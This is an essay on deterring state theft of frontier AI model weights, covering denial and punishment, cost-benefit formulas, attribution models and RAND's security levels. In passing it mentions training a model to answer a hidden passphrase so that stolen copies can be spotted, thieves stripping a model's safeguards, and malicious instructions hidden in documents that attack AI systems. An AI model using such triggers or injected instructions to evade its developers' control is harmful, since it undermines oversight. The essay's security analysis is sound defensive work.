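# Deterring the theft of frontier AI models: threats of punishment and defences that deny success

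## Stolen model weights and the two ways to deter a thief

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build them at great expense. During training, software adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, which anyone with access can copy. Weight theft means copying them without permission, whether by breaking into a network, through an insider or by gaining physical access to the machines.

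Deterrence means trying to prevent an act by changing what the other side expects to come of it. The practice is old, but scholars developed most of the theory in the first two decades of the Cold War, while thinking about nuclear weapons. A government can try to deter the theft of AI models in two ways. It can threaten to retaliate against any state that steals weights, or it can work with the companies to make theft so likely to fail, or the stolen file of so little use, that an attempt is not worth the trouble. Theorists call the first approach punishment and the second denial.

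### Why a state might want the file

Most frontier models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, whereas anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that closed models are on average more capable. Their cost and capability make them attractive to attackers ranging from amateur hackers to states. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes the security researcher Sella Nevo and colleagues on why a thief would take the weights, which carry the result of the computing power, prepared data and improved algorithms used to make the model. In some cases, a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of what training it cost. This is true only in some cases because the thief still needs chips and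 competent engineers to run the model.

A state probably has stronger reasons than money to steal a model. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a theft could wipe out what may be years of technological lead and worsen a race between rivals, and the thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass it on. The developer could not supervise what happened next, as the Israeli news article *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) points out.

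Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, is more sceptical about several of these motives. Selling public access to a stolen model would earn little, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights reveal the model's architecture but not much about how it was trained. Other states might pay $100 million or more for a copy, though Banerjee doubts even that if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. (Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year.) The strongest remaining motive is early access to a model that its developer has not released. If a company's internal model made its AI research five times as fast, a thief could in principle get the same acceleration. On this reasoning, thieves have the most to gain from the newest models, and the gain shrinks as competitors catch up.

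A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without touching the weights, by training a new model on the original's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale (Johnson, 2026, *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). Locking up the weights does not stop distillation, because a distiller needs only the access that a customer has.

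### What makes this theft hard to deter

A thief who steals model weights takes a copy. The developer still has its own file and its service runs as before, so the loss itself does not alert the developer. When a state seizes a ship or a strip of land, by contrast, the owner knows at once, and there is something to give back.

The theft may therefore go unnoticed, depending partly on what the thief does next. Banerjee observes that a developer could train its model to give a telltale response to a hidden passphrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious model that appears in public. This catches a thief who publishes the model or sells open access to it, but not an intelligence service that runs it on its own closed network. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish the model, because being found out would be diplomatically damaging. The uses a state has most reason to want are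 thus the least likely to reveal the theft. This is a greater problem for punishment than for defences that block theft, which work the same way whether or not the thief is known. A government can retaliate only for a theft it has noticed, and only after attribution, which means working out who carried out the intrusion with enough confidence to act.

The theft also can't be reversed. Once the thief has one copy, there may soon be more, and retaliation won't recover any of them. The damage shrinks with time, since a model that leads the field today will be ordinary in a year or two. Until then, though, the threat of punishment has to deter the thief before the weights are copied, and one successful theft may be all the thief needs.

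### What is publicly known about actual thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems.

The finding still appears to hold a year later. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of five levels on a scale from the research institute RAND, which is too low to keep out skilled state hackers. Accounts of that story by ynet, Mehta (*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*) and Faisal (2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*) all describe theft by a state as a future danger, and none names a case. According to Faisal, Anthropic disputes the reviews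 because it says RAND had no access to its internal systems. News stories about weak security are not an inventory of incidents, so they support the finding only weakly.

Intruders broke into at least two AI companies in 2026. In May, a group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems were unaffected. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI while testing its security, according to CBS News's *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They reached private code, according to International Business Times's *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to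 Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

Outsiders gained access to Mythos, a restricted model Anthropic built for cybersecurity work, as Tom's Hardware recounts in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Access to a model is worth much less to a thief than its weights, because the company can cut off the user. In a separate lapse, an access path to several models stayed open for weeks, but nobody took weights through it, according to Anthropic's own risk report, which The Next Web examined in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Insiders are also a danger. US prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room, allegedly to capture confidential talk about the technology, as Law360 reports in *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

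Model weights have leaked from companies before. Al-Sibai's *Loose Lips* reports that Meta's LLaMA model appeared on the message board 4chan in 2023, most likely through someone to whom Meta had given early access. In 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of one of its old models, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. In November 2022 Anlatan, the small company behind the generator NovelAI, complained to Google about a notebook distributing leaked checkpoint files, which are saved weights. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face reposted the complaint under the title *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*.

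Whether these count depends on the definition. Someone who publishes weights that a company lent them has arguably stolen them as an insider, and the NovelAI files may have come from an outright break-in. The 2025 finding is safest if narrowed to say that nobody has publicly confirmed that a state or anyone else broke into a leading developer and stole a frontier model's weights. We still can't infer much from this about how many thefts have happened, because a competent thief leaves the original in place and keeps quiet, and a victim who finds out may have commercial or intelligence reasons to keep quiet too.

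### Denial, punishment and defence

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by denial from deterrence by punishment in a 1959 paper, *Deterrence by Denial and Punishment*, and developed the idea in his book *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening to harm whoever commits it. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by convincing the actor that it will probably fail or bring little benefit. In Snyder's Cold War setting, bombers that could destroy Soviet cities deterred mainly by punishment, because they could retaliate for an invasion of West Germany but could not stop the army from crossing the border. Ground forces able to halt that army deterred by denial.

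Snyder separated both from defence. Deterrence influences an opponent's intentions beforehand, while defence reduces the harm if the opponent goes ahead anyway. For weights, defence covers any measure that stops an attempted theft or limits its damage, whether or not it discourages the attempt. The same equipment can deter and defend to very different degrees. If a laboratory secretly installs a device that cuts the connection whenever an unusually large file starts to leave the building, the device is a good defence but deters nobody, because no thief knows about it. A heavily advertised security programme with little behind it might deter thieves for a while, but it would not protect the weights if someone tried to steal them.

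To deter thieves by denial, a laboratory therefore has to let them know that its protections are strong, preferably without revealing how they work. Thieves can also learn this by failing repeatedly, but relying on that carries some risk for the laboratory.

### Why "delete it" is a different kind of demand

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling, an economist who brought game theory to military strategy, also distinguished deterrence from compellence. A deterrent threat asks the opponent not to start something. Compellence uses threats or force to make an opponent do something, or undo something already done. Schelling pointed out that a state that deters can announce its terms and wait indefinitely, leaving the next move to the opponent, while a state that compels has to set a deadline, because otherwise the opponent can put off complying. A government that never steals can also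 say that it had no plan to, whereas a government that gives way to a demand does so visibly and loses face.

Warning a potential thief not to steal model weights is deterrence, but demanding that a thief delete weights it has already stolen is compellence, and a difficult case of it. To comply openly, the thief would have to admit the theft and then prove that no copy remained on any drive, which no inspection could establish. The government making the demand could not tell whether the thief had complied, so it would not know when to lift the pressure. Warning the thief not to publish the weights or sell them to a third country is still deterrence, because it asks the thief to refrain from something it has not yet done.

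### Four measures sorted

A server that stores weights in encrypted form and releases the key only inside protected hardware is a defence in any case. It is also deterrence by denial to the extent that would-be thieves know of it and expect to come away with a useless file. A public promise of sanctions against any state caught stealing weights is deterrence by punishment, because it adds a penalty without changing the thief's chance of getting the file.

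A covert operation that disables the thief's hacking tools is harder to classify as denial or punishment. In the short run it is a forward defence, since the thief cannot attack with those tools until it rebuilds them. If such operations are frequent enough that the thief expects every campaign to fail, they work as denial. If an operation follows a theft and the thief understands it as a response, it is punishment, because the thief loses the money and time it spent on the tools. Secrecy makes that understanding less likely, since a thief whose tools stop working may blame a bug or a rival. If it does not connect the loss with the theft, the loss gives it no reason to expect punishment for stealing again.

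Limits on chip exports can work as denial of benefit or as punishment, depending on when they apply. A standing limit, in force whether or not anyone steals, is denial of benefit, because a thief can have the model's weights and still lack the chips to run it widely. The same limit is punishment if a government holds it in reserve and imposes it only when a theft comes to light. A government cannot get full use out of both, since it cannot threaten to withhold chips it already withholds. A standing limit may also make theft more appealing. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a state with too few chips to train its own model could have more reason to steal one.

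### Deterring whom, from what, and compared with what

Whether weight theft can be deterred depends partly on who the thief is. American courts can reach an employee of an American laboratory, but they mostly cannot reach a foreign intelligence officer working from an office at home, whose government makes the decision to steal. The hard case, and the most important one here, is a state with capable hackers and a strong interest in AI.

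The act to be deterred also needs specifying. A government might hope to discourage attempts to break in, copying the weights, using the copy, or transferring it to others. A threat that fails to deter break-ins could still deter transfers.

A deterrent has worked if fewer attempts occur than would have occurred without it, but nobody can observe how many would have occurred. A year without a known theft might reflect fear of retaliation, good security, lack of interest or poor detection. Deterrence can also be partial. Suppose, for illustration, that a state makes ten attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A threat that scares off half the attempts lowers this to 1 − 0.9^5, about 41%. Better security that halves each attempt's chance of success, but discourages none of them, lowers the original 65% to 1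 − 0.95^10, about 40%. If the same security also persuades the state to give up on half its attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.95^5, about 23%.

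## When stealing pays: the thief's calculation

The number of attempts that a threat or better security deters depends on what thieves expect to gain and lose by trying. Economists usually model an attacker as someone who compares the expected gains and losses and goes ahead if the gains are larger. No government decides exactly this way, but the calculation is useful because it shows how large a punishment would have to be to make up for weak security.

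### A formula for one campaign

A campaign here is one sustained effort to steal a model's weights, from choosing the target to getting the file out. It costs the thief C, which covers salaries, servers and any hacking tools that become useless because the victim discovers them. The campaign succeeds with probability p, and success gives the thief weights worth V. The thief's average gain, not counting retaliation, is therefore pV − C.

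If the victim's government retaliates, the thief loses L. For that to happen, somebody has to detect the campaign, investigators have to attribute it to the right state, and the government has to decide to act. The chance of punishment, q, is the product of these three probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The expected punishment is qL, and the campaign is not worth running when

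pV − C − qL < 0

Denial affects p and V, and punishment affects q and L. Good security also raises C, because the thief needs better people and tools.

V is what the weights are worth to the thief, which may differ a lot from what they cost the developer. Cantelli-Forti, Marasco and colleagues (2026), in *Make the Adversary Spend More*, use nearly the same formula to study decoy computer systems. They give the example of a patent that cost its owner $1 million but is worth far more to a competitor that already has production lines and customers. V also depends on the thief's alternatives. A state that could build an equivalent model in six months gains only six months by stealing one. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, points out that a frontier capability tends to get cheaper to reproduce once someone has demonstrated it.

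In the formula, the thief keeps V even if retaliation follows, which is not true in every model of deterrence. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models how a coalition decides whether to retaliate. In that model, an attacker that suffers retaliation is harmed by it and gets no benefit from the attack. That might suit an invasion that the defenders then reverse, but a thief that has copied a file still has the copy after sanctions are imposed.

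### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft, so there is no record from which to estimate p or q. Suppose the weights are worth $10 billion to the thief and a campaign costs $50 million.

Without a threat of retaliation, stealing pays unless p is below C/V, which here is 0.5%. Denial alone would have to defeat more than 99.5% of campaigns. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) contains the same threshold, where an attack stops paying once the chance of blocking it exceeds one minus the ratio of cost to benefit.

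Suppose that a campaign succeeds 20% of the time. The victim has a 50% chance of detecting it, investigators then have an 80% chance of attributing it correctly, and the government has a 30% chance of retaliating once it knows the culprit. Then q = 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.12. The thief expects to gain $2 billion minus the $50 million cost, or $1.95 billion, so L must exceed $1.95 billion ÷ 0.12, or $16.25 billion. If better security cuts p to 5%, the required loss falls to $3.75 billion. The table adds two cases in which the government is 90% likely to retaliate, and one in which the weights are worth $1 trillion.

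| Value of the weights (V) | Chance of success (p) | Chance that an identified thief suffers retaliation | Chance of punishment (q) | Loss needed to deter (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20% | 30% | 12% | $16.25 billion |
| $10 billion | 5% | 30% | 12% | $3.75 billion |
| $10 billion | 20% | 90% | 36% | about $5.4 billion |
| $10 billion | 5% | 90% | 36% | $1.25 billion |
| $1 trillion | 5% | 30% | 12% | about $416 billion |

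Security and punishment reinforce each other here. Better security alone cuts the required loss by a factor of more than four, and a firmer readiness to retaliate alone cuts it by a factor of three. Together they reduce it from $16.25 billion to $1.25 billion, which a government could plausibly inflict through trade restrictions. In the last row, the thief believes the weights are worth $1 trillion, and even with fairly good security, only something close to economic warfare could inflict the required loss.

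In this example, the decision to retaliate is the weakest of the three links in q. The Stimson Center (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise treats cyber deterrence as more a question of political resolve than of technology.

The figures assume that the government punishes failed campaigns as readily as successful ones. If it acts only when the thief gets away with the weights, the expected punishment shrinks from qL to pqL, and L has to exceed $81.25 billion when p is 20% and $75 billion when p is 5%. Better security then hardly lowers the required punishment, because it reduces the chance of punishment in the same proportion as the chance of success. A government that wants good security to strengthen its threats therefore has to punish attempts, although it is hard to build a case for sanctions over a break-in that took nothing.

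### Trying twenty times

A thief can run more than one campaign. If each campaign independently has a 5% chance of success (p) and a 12% chance of punishment (q), twenty campaigns give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^20) and a 92% chance of at least one punishment (1 − 0.88^20).

If a thief will stop once it has the weights, the loss needed to deter it does not depend on how many times it can try. Each new campaign offers the same odds as the last, so if the first is worth running, the twentieth is too. But a state that keeps trying, and is willing to be punished once or twice, will probably get the weights eventually, even if security stops nineteen campaigns in twenty.

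If punishment followed each campaign immediately, it would come before the first success about 70% of the time, giving the thief a reason to reconsider while it still had nothing. But investigations take months, and a determined service may run several more campaigns before they finish.

Treating campaigns as independent is also a simplification. A laboratory that catches one campaign will usually fix the flaw that let the intruders in, which lowers the next campaign's chance of success, but a flaw that nobody has noticed may let every campaign through. Later penalties may also be smaller, because a government that has already cut off trade with the thief's technology companies has less left to threaten.

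### Cheap attempts

Deterrence by denial focuses on making attacks fail, but an attacker who loses almost nothing by trying has little reason to hold back, even when success is very unlikely. Karl Mueller, a defence analyst, makes this point in a footnote to his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and four others. He is discussing attacks meant to slow a rival's AI development, some of which he notes would take very little investment, but the same reasoning applies equally to theft.

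In the formula this is the threshold p < C/V. With V at $10 billion and a $50 million campaign, it was 0.5%. For a campaign that costs only $1 million, the laboratory would have to hold the thief's chance of success below 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. At the other extreme, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, who drew up RAND's security levels, describe a top class of attacker that can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. An operation on that scale is a losing bet at anything below a 10% chance of success, which is a far more forgiving target. (If the weights are worth $1 trillion, the 10% falls to 0.1%.)

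So Mueller's caveat applies most to cheap campaigns and least to the elaborate ones that worry security experts most. But cheap campaigns are also the easiest to stop. Security that leaves a billion-dollar operation with a fair chance might well defeat nearly every million-dollar one. Even so, a laboratory has to meet the threshold at every level of spending, because the thief chooses how much to spend and can try cheap methods first.

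The cost of attacking is probably falling, too. Cantelli-Forti and colleagues argue that language models reduce an intruder's costs for scanning networks and adapting to defences. They conclude that a defender can't raise costs enough to deter an attacker that values the target extremely highly. Decoys can still delay such an attacker and help the defender gather intelligence, while modest added costs can deter opportunists.

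A threat of punishment can fill some of the gap. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 1% chance of success. Denial alone would not deter the thief, who expects to gain $99 million. With q at 0.12, a penalty of a little over $825 million would make the expected gain negative. Mueller's caveat is much less of a problem for good security backed by a modest threat than for denial alone.

Even where defences could deny a thief success, a laboratory may choose not to spend enough on them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study attacks on AI systems in use, such as malicious instructions hidden in documents. In their model, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them, and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a way in. They calculate the lowest spending that deters the attacker and, separately,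 the spending that is best for the defender. Under some conditions, the defender does best to spend nothing on either capability. A company has even less reason to pay for full deterrence when it bears only part of the harm from a theft and its government bears much of the rest.

### When the victim isn't sure who did it

So far q has been fixed, with one thief and one victim. In practice several states and criminal groups may want the same weights, and the victim may struggle to tell them apart. In the early 2000s, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and schematics for a Mars orbiter from American networks, in a breach later known as Titan Rain. The United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* puts this down to the problem of attribution. Investigators traced the intrusions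 to internet addresses in China, but other states could have routed their attacks through Chinese computers.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this situation with several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and only that attacker knows how much it would gain. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all the evidence about the incident, such as the style of the malicious code or the location of the servers. She decides whether to retaliate and against whom. She benefits from punishing the guilty party and loses from punishing an innocent one. The signal can be wrong in three ways: it can indicate an attack when there was none (a false alarm), miss a real attack (a detection failure), or point to the wrong attacker (misidentification).

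The defender retaliates against a suspect if she is confident enough of its guilt. The more a mistaken response would harm her relative to the benefit of a correct one, the more confidence she needs. An attacker goes ahead if its gain exceeds the harm it would suffer from retaliation multiplied by how much attacking raises the chance of retaliation.

This second rule refines the thief's formula. If a state might be punished because of a false alarm even when it does nothing, it has less to lose by stealing. Suppose this risk is 4% in the first row of the table. Stealing then raises the chance of punishment by eight percentage points instead of twelve, and the loss needed to deter the state rises from $16.25 billion to about $24 billion.

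Baliga and colleagues' main finding is that attackers embolden one another. If one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less. The others then run less risk of punishment, so they attack more too. A government that threatens only its one or two most notorious rivals therefore leaves everyone else freer to attack, and the extra attacks make it less certain that those rivals are behind any given incident. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korea as cover at the 2018 Winter Olympics by running an attack through North Korean internet addresses.

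The model has only one equilibrium, meaning one set of strategies that nobody would gain by changing, so luck does not decide whether this feedback loop produces near-peace or a free-for-all. There is only one because suspicion is relative. If all attackers doubled their attacks, each would look at least as guilty as before and would face just as much retaliation.

### How better detection can backfire

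Better information usually strengthens deterrence in this model. Reducing false alarms always helps, because each remaining alarm is more convincing. Detecting more attacks always helps if the newly detected ones point reliably to the right culprit, or if detection and identification are independent, so that the newly detected attacks carry the same mix of clues as those already being detected. Otherwise it may not help, because missing an attack can be better than detecting it and blaming someone else.

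Better detection does harm when the additional attacks it catches are especially hard to attribute. In the paper's numerical example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are potential attackers. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. An attack that looks Saudi is therefore certainly Saudi, and one that looks Israeli has about a 76% chance of being Israeli, so Iran retaliates in both cases. This threat deters each attacker when it has little to gain, so Israel uses 80% of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia uses 50%.

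Then Iran's detection improves until it catches every Israeli attack, but the third it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now more likely to be Israeli, so Iran stops retaliating for it. Saudi Arabia no longer risks retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. Some of those attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence about Israeli-looking attacks below 75% too. Iran stops retaliating altogether, so Israel also attacks at every opportunity. With the opportunities in the example, the overall chance of an attack rises from 43% to 67%, even though Iran misses fewer attacks.

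This can happen only if the newly detected attacks resemble another attacker's work and are numerous enough that a previously convincing clue no longer makes the defender confident enough to act. The attackers also need at least a rough idea of what the defender can tell.

An AI company could create these conditions by installing a monitor that detects large outgoing transfers but cannot identify their recipients. If the thefts it caught passed through the same rented servers that one known group favours, traces of those servers would no longer be strong evidence against that group. The monitor might still be well worth having because it could stop a transfer in progress, but the model leaves out this defensive benefit because it covers only retaliation.

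Seeking more certainty about who carried out an attack can also backfire. Suppose American investigators learn that North Korean malware sometimes contains a distinctive snippet of code. Finding the snippet proves that North Korea was responsible, but an attack without it now seems less likely to be North Korean than before, so the United States becomes more hesitant to respond. In the paper's example, which has a single attacker, learning about the snippet raises the chance of an attack from a quarter to a third.

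### Committing in advance

According to Baliga and colleagues, a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, because all attackers then attack less. But the best policy is selective. In one example, a defender without a commitment retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is weak or strong. With a commitment, it retaliates three-quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence. The firmer threat prevents so many attacks that weak evidence is then more likely to be a false alarm.

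*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019) opens with a theft of fighter-jet plans that seems to come from China, though the evidence is inconclusive. It recommends hitting back hard when the origin of an attack is clear and holding off when it isn't. It also advises aiming threats at the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes something similar for weight theft. The United States would commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, in a detailed and largely classified policy, and would publish a shorter, vaguer version. The attribution model supports this commitment as long as it is limited to thefts for which there is good evidence.

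In the model, adding a milder form of retaliation to the defender's options can undermine deterrence, because a defender in doubt will be tempted to use the milder option where it would otherwise have used a stronger one. Adding a more destructive option always strengthens deterrence in the model.

All these results assume that the defender wants to retaliate once it is sure of the culprit, but whether it wants to is often in doubt. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) also let the defender send signals about its ability to retaliate that the attacker cannot verify, in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*. These signals deter attacks in some of the model's equilibria but not all.

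### Certainty against severity

In the thief's formula, a more likely punishment can substitute for a heavier one. A 36% chance of losing $5.4 billion deters about as well as a 12% chance of losing $16.25 billion, because the expected loss is about the same. People who commit crimes don't seem to think this way. In *Deterrence*, a review of the criminological research, Daniel Nagin concludes that potential offenders respond much more to the certainty of getting caught than to the severity of the punishment.

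Most evidence suggests that harsher sentences do little to deter crime. In California, people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, a real effect but a small one for so long a sentence. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending did not drop measurably at 18, when young people become liable to adult penalties.

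Changes in policing have a clearer effect on crime. When German forces arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery immediately rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, changed less. In Minneapolis, a randomised experiment roughly doubled patrols at some of the places with the most crime, and calls to the police about crime fell by 6% to 13% compared with similar places that didn't get the extra patrols.

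Nagin points out that the certainty of punishment, like q, is a chain of probabilities (arrest, prosecution, conviction, sentence), and almost all the evidence concerns the first, arrest. That evidence therefore supports better detection and attribution more than firmer promises to retaliate. He also thinks that police deter mainly as "sentinels", whose presence persuades people not to try, which resembles denial at least as much as punishment. Severity still can't be zero. In one experiment, courts got people to pay overdue fines by making a short spell in jail nearly certain if they didn't, and the jail still had to be unpleasant.

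The comparison with states fails in several ways. Nagin suggests that certainty matters so much partly because an arrest has consequences beyond the court's sentence, such as the disapproval of friends and family and the loss of social standing. An intelligence officer whom a foreign government names as a hacker may suffer none of this at home, and may even be promoted. Identifying a state also achieves much less than arresting a person. The police can hold a suspect, and a court must then deal with the case. A state remains free to act after investigators name it, and the victim's government must decide whether retaliation is worth the harm it might bring on itself.

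The severity of punishment might also matter more to states than to street criminals. Governments employ people to estimate the consequences of sanctions, and a trade embargo takes effect quickly, whereas the last ten years of a long prison sentence are decades away. The research on crime is therefore a reason, but not a strong one, to prioritise better detection and attribution over harsher threats.

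### What the formula leaves out

The thief acts on its own beliefs about p, q, V and L, which may be wrong. Suppose a laboratory's security really holds p to 5%, q is 0.12, and the government threatens a loss of $5 billion. That should be enough to deter the theft. But if the thief's hackers are overconfident and tell their leaders they have a 20% chance of success, the campaign looks profitable and the state goes ahead.

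Beliefs about V may be even less reliable. Mueller argues that leaders' expectations of advanced AI matter more for stability than what the technology can do, and he advises the United States not to oversell its military potential. He doubts that this advice will have much effect, because companies looking for investment have strong reasons to oversell it. A company that tells investors its next model will decide the balance of power also gives foreign intelligence services a reason to steal the weights.

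Within a state, an intelligence agency gets the credit for a successful theft, while exporters and other ministries bear most of the cost of sanctions. If the agency makes the decision and counts only a tenth of the national loss, the loss needed to deter it rises from the $3.75 billion in the table to $37.5 billion. The agency may also treat its hackers' salaries as money already spent, and so underestimate the cost of each attempt. Political leaders who approve every major operation would correct some of these errors, but an outside government can rarely tell how closely they supervise the agency.

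Finally, the formula assigns a value of zero to not stealing, but leaders who believe they are losing a race may see inaction as a disaster. Mueller recalls that Japan started a ruinous war in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and he thinks Chinese leaders who foresaw a decisive defeat in AI might feel something similar. The harm they hope to avoid by stealing is added to V, and the trillion-dollar row of the table shows a moderate version of this. If they fear defeat more than any punishment an opponent could impose, no value of L deters them, and good security can stop the theft but will not discourage the attempt. Mueller suggests making the status quo easier for the rival to accept, for example through joint AI projects or greater openness about intentions, which would lower V without changing security.

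## Deterrence by denial: securing laboratories and making stolen weights less useful

Denial lowers either the chance of success (p) or the value of the weights (V) in the thief's formula. Laboratories have put most of their effort into lowering p through better security, and nearly everyone who discusses that effort uses a scale from a single study.

### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to get at a model's weights, from software flaws and stolen passwords to tampering with suppliers' equipment, blackmailing staff and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of them somewhere. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies before publishing the report.

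The study sorts attackers into five classes by their resources, and experts scored how feasible each attack method is for each class. Eight methods are probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for capable states. A company that prepares only for criminals has no reason to guard against those eight. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against the attacker class of the same number and includes everything in the levels below it.

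| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Basic access controls, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, a log of every sensitive access, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
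| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for weights not in public service, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing means hardware that keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor.

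Each year, the most capable states can run more than a hundred of the "standard" operations that SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of top-priority ones. A government that badly wants a leading model would probably make the theft a top priority, so SL5 is the relevant level in that case. SL4 might still discourage such a government a little, since it would have to use one of its few top-priority operations on the laboratory and give up some other target.

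### Where the laboratories stand

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay in a security newsletter, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, as did the security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026. Anthropic disputes the reviews, but it does not claim in its own documents to be protected from the strongest states.

Anthropic put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The same month, it narrowed the range of attackers the standard covers. The standard had left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the change extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised, according to Anthropic's policy history (2026). In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of security and safety goals, Anthropic (2026) hopes to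 remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but says it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends security levels that Google has not necessarily reached. It recommends "SL2+" (SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers) for models that could greatly help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends SL3 once AI has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 once a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost. It does not recommend SL5 for any model. Google accepts that states might want a model with strong hacking skills, but argues that automated defences would limit the harm from a theft and that higher security would slow innovation too much.

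The framework also lets Google accept a lower level if its protections match those on comparable models elsewhere. If every company reasoned this way, they could all stay at SL2. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, supports the move to SL2+ but finds that the framework still relies on Google's judgement, with little external accountability.

Anthropic's policy is similarly conditional. Since February 2026 it has recommended SL4 for the whole industry without promising to reach it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because otherwise Anthropic would fall behind. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objects that a company should aim for at least the standard it thinks everyone needs.

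OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. The measures it listed included isolated testing, stronger encryption and more monitoring. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of any model at that level, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

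Together, these documents describe companies that have prepared for criminals and ordinary insiders. A state that recruits an employee, or makes the theft a top priority, has a much better chance of succeeding.

### What SL5 would cost

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority state operation. Nevo, who led the RAND study, wants the American government to start with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and then build full-scale SL5 data centres for tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the centres and run them with private partners, much as it does its national laboratories. Part of the money would presumably buy computing capacity that the companies want anyway, so the security alone would cost less than the total.

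Nevo does not expect the market to pay for this. A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and if it spends heavily on security, it falls behind competitors that don't. He therefore suggests developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which would not slow research in the meantime.

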